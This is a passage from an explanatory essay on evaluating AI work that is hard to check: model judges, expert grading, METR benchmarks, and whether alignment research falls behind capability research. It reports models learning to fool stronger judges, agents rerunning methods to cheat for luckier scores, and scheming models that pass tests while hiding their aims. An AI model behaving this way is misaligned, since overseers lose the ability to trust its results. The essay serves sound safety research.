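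The earlier comparison between a cheap proxy and an expert shows roughly how good the judge has to be. If a judge costs one cent an answer, $10,000 buys a million scores instead of 200 from the expert. Assuming the same bell curve, the answer the judge scores highest will be better on average than the expert's if the judge's scores have a correlation of about 0.57 or more with true quality. That is not very demanding, but it applies to picking one answer from a fixed pool. A model in training can learn the judge's weaknesses, which lowers the correlation.

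The streetlight effect can also reappear inside a rubric. A criterion that checks for a warning about aspirin is much easier to write than one that checks whether a frightening diagnosis was explained kindly. A lab that trains on medical rubrics therefore extends training mostly to the parts of medicine that people can list as criteria.

### Will better models be better judges?

Optimists reply that judges will improve along with the models they grade. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Leike argues that judging is usually easier than producing. For example, people can tell which smartphone they prefer without being able to build one. He accepts that there are exceptions, such as in cryptography.

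Ball reports a correlation of 0.94 between a model's size and its accuracy as a verifier. He contrasts this with human raters, who disagree on 30 to 50 percent of subtle comparisons however much computing power a lab has. This is a single company's result, and a verifier that is accurate on a fixed set of answers may not stay accurate when it grades a model trained to get high scores from it.

Training results give some evidence that better judges help. In one coding study that Gupta and Joshi include, the best reward was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. In another study, judges that were at most 81 percent accurate made a model worse than it was before training, while those that were at least 92 percent accurate improved it. If better models keep raising judges from the lower range to the higher one, the optimists will be right about a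 lot of hard-to-check work.

Better models may also make new checks possible. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving the same research-reproduction task to 12 models from a three-year period. The earliest models got so little right that there was almost nothing for a check to score, and people might have concluded that the task was impossible to verify. Some work may look uncheckable today for the same reason, though one task is weak evidence for this.

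However, the models being judged improve as well. According to the survey, judges that reason before scoring resisted one kind of cheating better than judges that don't, but the models trained against them learned to write answers that fooled an even stronger judge, which the researchers had used as their standard of quality. In a separate study that didn't involve training, a verifier without reference answers caught 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a strong model's.

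A lab could easily miss such a decline. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer, the weak model is right half the time, and the strong one is right 80 percent of the time. The share of accepted answers that are wrong falls from 24 percent for the weak model to 17 percent for the strong one, so the verifier's approval looks more trustworthy. But $J$ falls from 0.68 to 0.17, so the strong model gets only a quarter as much reward as the weak one for being right instead of wrong.

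## Can broader evaluation redirect the pressure?

Training a model takes millions of scores, but comparing a few finished models takes far fewer. A lab can therefore pay experts to judge finished models on work that would be too expensive to have them score throughout training. Their judgments change what the lab optimizes only if someone acts on them, for example by releasing a different version of the model or changing how the lab trains the next one.

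Choosing between versions of a model may not change much. Imagine ten versions, all trained on checkable tasks, whose true success rates on work that experts must judge average 40 percent, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A lab that knew those rates could pick a version about 3 points above average. With only 20 expert grades per version, the noise in the scores is much larger than the true differences, and the top scorer is on average only about half a point above average. With 200 grades per version, which would cost $100,000 in total at $50 a grade, the expected gain is about 1.5 points.

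A lab can gain more from an evaluation by finding out why the model's work fell short. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark with tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's, without being told which is which, and explain their choice. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, so OpenAI prompted it to convert its files to images and check the layout. The share of agents that checked their work this way rose from 15 to 97 percent. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86 to 64 percent, and the model's win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

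No exact check had required a readable slide, so this is a case of a broad evaluation changing a model's work. But OpenAI changed only the instructions and a few tools, and the experiment doesn't show that the company later trained its models differently.

### Two thousand hours of grading

Expert grading is expensive even when a lab uses it only for evaluation. In GDPval, each model attempted 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt. That made 1,980 comparisons, which took over an hour each on average. If the experts made every comparison separately, grading one model took about 2,000 hours, or $300,000 at the $150 an hour that METR (2026) assumes for a junior AI researcher. GDPval's tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, so doing all 220 would take less expert time than grading one model's attempts at them.

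The experts agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time, counting a tie as half an agreement with a win or a loss. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time. OpenAI's automated grader, which is much cheaper, agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time. It runs on GPT-5, and it agreed with the experts less on work by OpenAI's more capable models, which fits other evidence that models favor their own answers. A lab that used the grader to compare its newest model with a rival's could easily be misled.

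Evaluators can raise agreement by choosing which judgments to include. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers score proposals for AI safety research, discuss their disagreements and then revise their scores. They kept only the judgments that the researchers made with strong confidence, which left 92 pairs of proposals. The paper estimates that researchers agree with the benchmark's answers on these pairs 77 percent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time.

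The filter makes the answers more trustworthy, but it probably also removes many close calls, so even an evaluation built around judgment can end up favoring easy cases. A model could then do well by telling clearly good proposals from clearly bad ones and still be little help to a funder choosing between two plausible ones.

A grader's standards can also drift. Schipper (2026), in *Eight reports, one bar*, describes judging eight entries in a three-day research competition, with 20 to 30 minutes for each. A script he wrote to monitor his scoring showed that his standard had dropped by three quarters of a level. This is one judge's experience, but it suggests giving different judges the same entries in different orders.

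Model judges also have trouble with long lists of criteria. In *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) showed Claude Haiku 5.5 an answer that encouraged a parent to give melatonin to a 10-year-old. The model found a violation when it checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, but not when it checked a long set of rules that included the same one. All the models they tested became less consistent as the set grew, almost always because they became more lenient. Clearer rules and extra training helped, but asking the judge to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help. Checking fifty criteria in one pass takes less compute than checking them separately, but it may inflate the score.

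Evaluators can sometimes use judging panels that already exist. In an Epoch AI podcast, the organization's head of benchmarking, Greg Burnham, praises the International Mathematical Olympiad, where two judges mark every solution against a detailed rubric. Google submitted its model's solutions anonymously, and the judges marked them as they marked the students'. Burnham suggests doing the same with short-story contests and peer review, though he admits that some academic fields already lack reviewers and AI companies might have to pay for the extra work. Human grading also means that nobody can test a new model on the day it comes out, which he considers acceptable.

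### Late results, secret tasks and new tasks

Some qualities don't show up until long after a panel has finished. The team with the compression library won't know for two years whether its new code is easy to maintain, and by then it will probably have stopped using the model that wrote it. The team could still use the result to see which of its early measures had predicted trouble. If one reviewer's warnings usually came true and a complexity score predicted nothing, the team would know to give the reviewer more weight than the score when evaluating the next model.

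Records of everyday use, such as those Naam relies on, are a faster way to see real work, but companies decide what to publish. According to Naam, Anthropic has released less detail than OpenAI.

Evaluators also try to keep their tasks out of training data. When METR started agents from an old record in the NanoGPT speedrun, it found signs that the training data had contaminated the test. An agent that has read about later improvements can repeat them without discovering anything. Starting from a recent record avoids this, but recent records already include improvements made by AI, so fewer easy improvements remain.

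Keeping a benchmark secret can't stop a lab from training on similar tasks. Burnham points out that a lab might happen to buy a training environment that closely resembles a hidden benchmark. This overlap isn't always a problem. If labs bought hundreds of varied office-work environments to do well on a secret test of office work, their models would probably get better at office work. The overlap is harmful when a lab can raise the score by teaching its model something peculiar to the test.

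Tasks also become too easy as models improve. In January 2026, METR more than doubled the number of long tasks in its suite and changed or removed others that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. It then had to re-estimate the time horizons of 14 models. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) wrote that models had nearly saturated even the larger suite. Epoch AI had a similar problem with MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. Models could already do many of the early tasks before Epoch AI released the benchmark.

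Replacing the tasks can distort the trend. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, notes that people design benchmarks to distinguish between current models, so the tasks depend partly on the models they measure. If evaluators always replace solved tasks with ones that the best models solve about half the time, scores will stay near 50 percent however fast the models improve. Statistical methods can link the old and new scales, but Lewis argues that the estimated size of each improvement then depends on the assumptions behind the link.

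### Adding up unlike scores

A lab that measures several things still has to decide which version of a model is better overall, and that decision affects what its engineers work on. Suppose a model scores 60 on checked tasks and 40 on judged tasks. The same money could buy 20 more points on the first or 2 more on the second. The total depends on how the lab combines the scores:

| Way of combining the scores | Now | After +20 on checked tasks | After +2 on judged tasks |
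|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 50 | 60 | 51 |
| Square root of the product | 49.0 | 56.6 | 50.2 |
| Lower of the two | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| Average, counting checked tasks only up to 60 | 50 | 50 | 51 |

Under a plain average, the checkable gain raises the overall score ten times as much. Adding judged tasks to an evaluation may therefore change very little if progress on the checked ones is much easier. Multiplying the scores penalizes imbalance, but not enough to change the choice here. Using only the lower of the two scores does change it, because more progress on checked tasks then adds nothing to the result.

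None of these rules determines whether 2 points of judgment are worth more than 20 points of maths. Lewis argues that benchmark scores can usually show which of two models is better but not by how much, because a point on one test has no fixed relation to a point on another. The rule of taking the lower score is especially sensitive to how each test is scored. If a more generous panel had given the same work 70 instead of 40, the checked score of 60 would be the lower one, and the rule would then reward the checkable gain.

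Noise causes more trouble. A judged score of 40 percent based on 96 pass-or-fail grades has a standard error of 5 points. If the lab pays for the 2-point improvement and tests the old and new versions on separate sets of 96 tasks, the new version will score lower than the old one about 39 percent of the time. The lower-score rule passes on all of this noise, whereas an average would pass on half. For the 2-point gain to equal two standard errors of the difference between versions, the lab would need about 4,800 grades for each version, which would cost $480,000 in total at $50 a grade.

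More measures make this worse. If a model's true score is 50 on each of ten judged measures, and each has a standard error of 5, the lowest measured score will average about 42. The lab might then spend months trying to fix a weakness when the low score was just bad luck.

The multitask model from economics suggests weakening the reward for checked work instead of relying so heavily on a noisy judgment. With a weighted average, the weight on checked tasks would have to fall below one-eleventh before the 2-point gain counted for more, since

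$$20w < 2(1-w)$$

only when $w < 1/11$. A cap, as in the table's last row, does this more selectively. The lab still insists on a score of 60 on checked tasks but gives no credit beyond it. The compression team could do the same by requiring every test to pass and the routine to reach a certain speed, then choosing the most readable version that qualifies.

A cap can discourage useful work if a checked score of 80 would make the model much more useful, or if training on checked tasks also improves its judgment. It makes the most sense when further checkable gains have little value and take effort away from something people need.

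### Putting a price on progress

In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, a more informative score than pass or fail. It is the budget at which an AI agent and people would make equal progress. The agent would make more progress on a smaller budget, and people would make more on a larger one.

METR estimated that a 1 percent improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun would cost people about $2,500. Claude Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300 on this task. People would achieve an improvement of about 1.3 percent for that amount, and so did the agent. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 would have had the same result on a pass/fail test with a 0.5 percent threshold, but their horizons differ by $1,000. The costs include compute for experiments, which made up 70 to 90 percent of the spending in most runs.

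In another note that month, METR (2026) discusses simpler measures, such as the spending an agent needs to reach a fixed score. The spending measure works only if the agent can reach that score. If the target had been a 2 percent speedup, none of the six models METR tested would have reached it in their runs.

The expenditure horizon also depends heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
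|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The two models even swap order in the first row, though the difference there is small. METR's estimate of human costs relies partly on interviews with two contributors, who had to remember how long their work had taken. The figures also cover only agents working alone, and The Decoder notes that METR hadn't tested newer models such as Opus 5.

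The measure still relies on an exact test of speed. METR lists "progress is cheap to verify" among its criteria for choosing a problem. The speedrun mostly meets this criterion, although the times vary enough that METR reran promising solutions more than 40 times each. By contrast, testing a new training method on one of the largest models could cost millions of dollars. Other parts of AI research have no number to improve, so an expenditure horizon can't cover them.

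METR asked the speedrun's maintainer which of the agents' changes were worth keeping. He estimated that about 70 percent of the ideas were worth keeping, but they accounted for only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. He called GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data the "coolest one." He rejected another of its changes, which stopped updating part of the network once training had almost reached the target, because it was too closely fitted to that target.

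His review gave METR a better account of what the agents had achieved, but only after they had finished. While they worked, the agents received only timings and training results, so nothing discouraged them from trying brittle shortcuts. To redirect their effort, METR would have had to give them his verdicts during the work or include his standards in the goal.

### When the chart becomes the goal

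An evaluation that influences labs gives them a reason to raise the score by any means available. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's time horizons on METR's chart. Burnham thinks labs have also tuned their models somewhat to ARC-AGI, a well-known set of reasoning puzzles. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that developers sometimes optimize for benchmarks in ways that don't carry over smoothly to real use.

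Expensive evaluations are harder to exploit because a lab can't run them as often. If a score has a standard error of 5 points, a lab that tests a thousand equally good versions and reports the best score will gain about 16 points by luck, while a lab that can afford only three tests will gain about 4.

But a lab can train a model against a cheaper approximation of an expensive test. OpenAI has made GDPval's automated grader public, so other developers could use it to score thousands of attempts. If a model learned to raise its score from the grader without doing better work, a panel of experts might notice, but only if someone paid for one. The grader is most useful for finding possible improvements, which experts can then confirm on new tasks.

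Using several kinds of measure helps because a trick that works on one often fails on another. Storing the compressed versions of twenty test files would improve the compression team's measured speed, but it wouldn't impress an engineer reading the code. Five panels of experts would offer less protection if they all preferred long, confident reports, because a model could satisfy all of them by writing that way. A good mix therefore needs measures with different weaknesses, such as an exact test, a panel and a later check on whether people still use the work.

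The competition over METR's chart also shows that a popular evaluation can attract effort, though at first that effort went mainly toward checkable work. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's newer tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America. Adding such tasks to an evaluation that labs already care about may redirect more effort than a separate benchmark that few people follow. But "borderline above the bar" makes a weaker headline than a time horizon of 12 hours, so labs may compete less over the new ratings.

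Outsiders can't easily tell whether any lab has changed its training in response to a broader evaluation. A better score could come from new priorities, a generally stronger model or training on similar tasks, and labs disclose little about what they train on. METR couldn't establish whether OpenAI or Anthropic had trained models on the NanoGPT speedrun, even though the speedrun's code and records are public.

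## Does alignment research lose out because its results are hard to check?

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes how a preference for measurable goals could harm a whole society. It begins with the example of a voter named Bob. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because nobody finds out quickly whether the help was good.

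Measurable goals are already easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap because it can search through far more strategies than people can. A police force that used it to reduce complaints and make citizens feel safer might end up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. For a while, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. Once the systems became too complex for people to understand, people would need AI to fix them too, and that AI would have its own easily measured goal. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong, because they really would be getting richer for a while.

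Christiano was describing what failure would look like, and wrote in the comments that his median expectation was that people would avoid a catastrophe. Carl Shulman replied that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build more trustworthy AI and undo much of the damage. That assumes AI can soon enough speed up alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend.

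### Why capability might pull ahead

Some researchers doubt that it will. Their argument has three premises:

1. AI speeds up research most where results can be checked.
2. Much of the research that makes models more capable has a score to raise.
3. Important parts of alignment research have no such score.

If all three are true, models will become more capable faster than people learn to make them safe.

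Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute give a detailed version of this argument in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They point out that a capability team can train a model, test it on a benchmark, change the training and repeat. The equivalent for alignment would be to release a powerful model and see whether it does something terrible. Nobody can do that safely, so alignment researchers study proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge what the results imply about the model they care about.

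Amdahl's law, an old rule about speeding up computer programs, gives a rough idea of how large the gap could get. If a share $c$ of a field's work becomes $s$ times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole field speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-c) + c/s}$$

Suppose AI can speed up 90 percent of capability research but only half of alignment research:

| Speedup of the checkable work | Capability research | Alignment research |
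|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 2.0 times |

Alignment research never gets more than twice as fast, because the half that is hard to check takes as long as before. But I made up the two shares, and there would be no gap if they were equal. The calculation also assumes that AI doesn't help at all with hard-to-check work, and that researchers with more free time can't finish that work any sooner.

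### The client who wants seven perpendicular lines

Leike argues that judging work is usually easier than producing it, and he has applied this to alignment research since at least 2022. He later helped lead a team at OpenAI that planned to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, and then have it solve the rest of the alignment problem. The team gave itself four years (Filan, 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*).

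In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike calls "evaluation is easier than generation" a very general principle that also holds for alignment research. His plan relies on this principle, as an earlier essay, *alignment mvp*, explains. If people can recognize a good alignment proposal, perhaps with help from AI they trust, they don't have to come up with any fundamentally new ideas themselves. He accepts that the plan is in trouble if people can't recognize good proposals.

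John Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, argues against handing alignment research to AI. He compares it to a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other and some in green ink. The client doesn't know enough to see that this is impossible, and would probably prefer an expert who just said yes. Wentworth thinks people who outsource alignment research would be in the same position, and that they couldn't fix failures by trying again because they wouldn't notice them. He advises learning more about alignment first, since even partial understanding makes someone a better client.

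People often hire experts for work they can't do themselves. Someone who knows nothing about wiring can still tell whether the lights come on, but the equivalent test for alignment might be dangerous. A review published with Wentworth's post makes a better objection, that ideas are generally easier to understand than to invent. Otherwise, someone who had solved alignment would be no better at convincing people than someone who hadn't. The reviewer thinks outsourcing could achieve something if people went one step at a time, with strong safeguards that don't exist yet.

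Leike could be right that evaluation is easier than generation, and Wentworth could still be right about the danger, because an easier task can still be too hard to do reliably. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI helps people decide whether the next is safe. If each decision has a 95 percent chance of being correct, the chance that ten in a row are correct is only about 60 percent. Some mistakes would do little harm, especially with weak models, and people might catch them in time. But the plan needs evaluation to be reliable for the strongest models, and showing that it is easier than generation doesn't establish that.

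### Two years of progress in one

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up capability research comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. METR published its findings on 5 November 2026, and Zvi quotes them at length. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own index of benchmark scores, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

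METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but called that estimate very uncertain. If the estimate is right, progress without AI's help would have been only about 1.2 times the old rate.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

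People have interpreted the public part differently. The podcaster Luisa Rodriguez describes Toby Ord's objection that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-time jump in ability. Allowing for that, he gets a speedup of about 1.4, which is still substantial. Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones, perhaps because it was catching up. METR adds that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

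This supports the claim that AI is speeding up work with a score. It can't show that AI speeds up other work less, because Anthropic's index covers only tasks that are easy to check, and it measures what models can do, not how fast alignment research is progressing. A researcher's comment in METR's interviews suggests why checking matters. The researcher said promising directions had turned up because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." That works only if people can soon tell which ideas are promising.

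### Capability research also takes judgment

A lab can't quickly check which large training run is worth paying for, or which idea deserves six months of work. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. When OpenAI's researchers named the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they likewise credited all of them to people.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's staff guessed its newest model made them about 12 times as productive. If half their work sped up that much and the other half didn't speed up at all, Amdahl's law would give an overall speedup of about 1.8, close to what METR measured. METR considers the staff's guesses very weak evidence, so the match may be a coincidence. But if a lot of capability research is also hard to speed up, the gap between the two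 fields will be smaller than in the table.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, takes some comfort from the fact that trouble with evaluating research can slow down capability work too, and that companies have good commercial reasons to fix it. He worries that the fix could come too late, after AI has begun to improve itself very quickly. A commenter on the essay adds that capability research can always use objective measures, such as revenue, and that a company can recover from a failure and try again. A company will eventually see a poor choice of training method in its results, but it might not discover that it misjudged a powerful model's safety until the model does serious damage.

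A model could be dangerous without being good at everything. Rodriguez mentions that Mythos found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. A program can often check whether an attack on a computer works, so models could get good at such attacks well before they are any good at judging a safety argument.

### Ten failures that do have a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) show in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that some alignment research suits AI very well. They studied ten kinds of bad behavior, including lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train the behavior out of a small model.

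Each agent read earlier research and a shared leaderboard, proposed a training method and wrote it up. If a monitoring model approved the code, the agent used the method to train a model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate evaluator then scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result for the others to build on. Automated discovery systems use the same loop, but here it was used to improve a training method.

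For each benchmark $b$, the score was the share of the distance from the untrained model to a perfect result that the method had covered:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this number over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and 2 percent on a third would score 17 percent, although the ordinary average is 34 percent. A method that made no progress on one of the benchmarks scored zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions. Some of the benchmarks relied on a model judge, so this research had a usable score even where it had no exact checker.

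For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced bad behavior in nearly all tests with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke it. But the failures didn't disappear. In two runs on agreeing with false beliefs, the full system closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap.

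The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was unequal, and Chen and colleagues treat it that way. The researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't test or revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. A monitor also found 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods, mostly agents rerunning an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, but none of the methods reported as the best involved cheating.

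In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65 percent on Petri's tests, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet was trying to raise the model's Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test here.

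### What ten benchmarks leave out

Chen and colleagues picked widely studied failures that people already knew how to measure. They acknowledge that the most dangerous failures of a future model may be new, or so rare in today's models that nobody has built a benchmark for them, which would leave an agent with no score to improve.

Other failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. If each test took a full day instead of half an hour of training, five agents would need a month to make 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Their success weakens the claim that alignment research produces nothing that can be scored, but they also worry that capability research gets feedback more easily.

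The benchmarks also can't rule out scheming, in which a model secretly pursues an aim of its own. A scheming model that recognized the tests could behave perfectly on all ten benchmarks. Christiano makes a similar point in the second part of his essay, where he argues that a system that wants influence has good reason to do well in training, because doing well is a good way to gain influence. In their larger experiments, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model more aware of being tested. That helps if the awareness is visible, but a model that hid it well could still pass.

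Someone also has to combine the evidence into a decision about whether to release a model. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest a model isn't scheming but share an assumption that nobody has noticed. Suppose there is a 1 in 5 chance that the model is scheming, and each study has a 50 percent chance of detecting it if it is. If all ten find nothing and their errors are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 1 in 4,100. But if the shared assumption has a 10 percent chance of being false, and none of the studies could detect scheming in that case, the same results leave a chance of about 1 in 41. That is a hundred times higher, even though every study may have reported its results correctly.

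People already make this kind of mistake without AI. Bowkis and colleagues think it would be worse if AIs did the research, because copies of one model share the same blind spots and because training on human approval removes mostly the errors people can see. There would also be far more papers to read.

### Using the easy part to help with the hard part

In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith hopes to get around this by first automating the alignment research that experiments or formal proofs can check. He would then use the results to make AI more trustworthy at conceptual work, such as deciding what a safety test really shows. For example, agents like those of Chen and colleagues might train a model to stop telling reviewers what they want to hear, and people could then rely on it a little more when it criticized a safety argument.

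The plan could still fail at the second step. METR found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task close to the conceptual work Carlsmith has in mind. Bowkis and colleagues are also doubtful about breaking a hard judgment into smaller ones, since someone still has to decide, for instance, how much an experiment on a weak model says about a strong one. They accept that this would help if each smaller judgment were easier than the original.

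METR's dealings with Anthropic are a small example of people checking a safety argument without an exact checker. In May 2026, METR reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about AI research. It found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small, poorly framed staff survey. In August, Anthropic reported that its AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, the threshold at which it had promised stronger precautions. METR later wrote that this report "overall understates the level of acceleration," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. When METR analyzed the company's private numbers, Rodriguez says, it got a factor of 1.97. Anthropic has since said in a stock market filing that it has crossed the threshold.

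This is encouraging for Leike's view, since outsiders found weaknesses in an argument they hadn't written. But it was an easier case than most conceptual work, because much of the dispute was about a number. It also took 11 weeks, and in that time Anthropic, at 1.9 times its old pace, would have made as much progress as it used to make in about 21 weeks.
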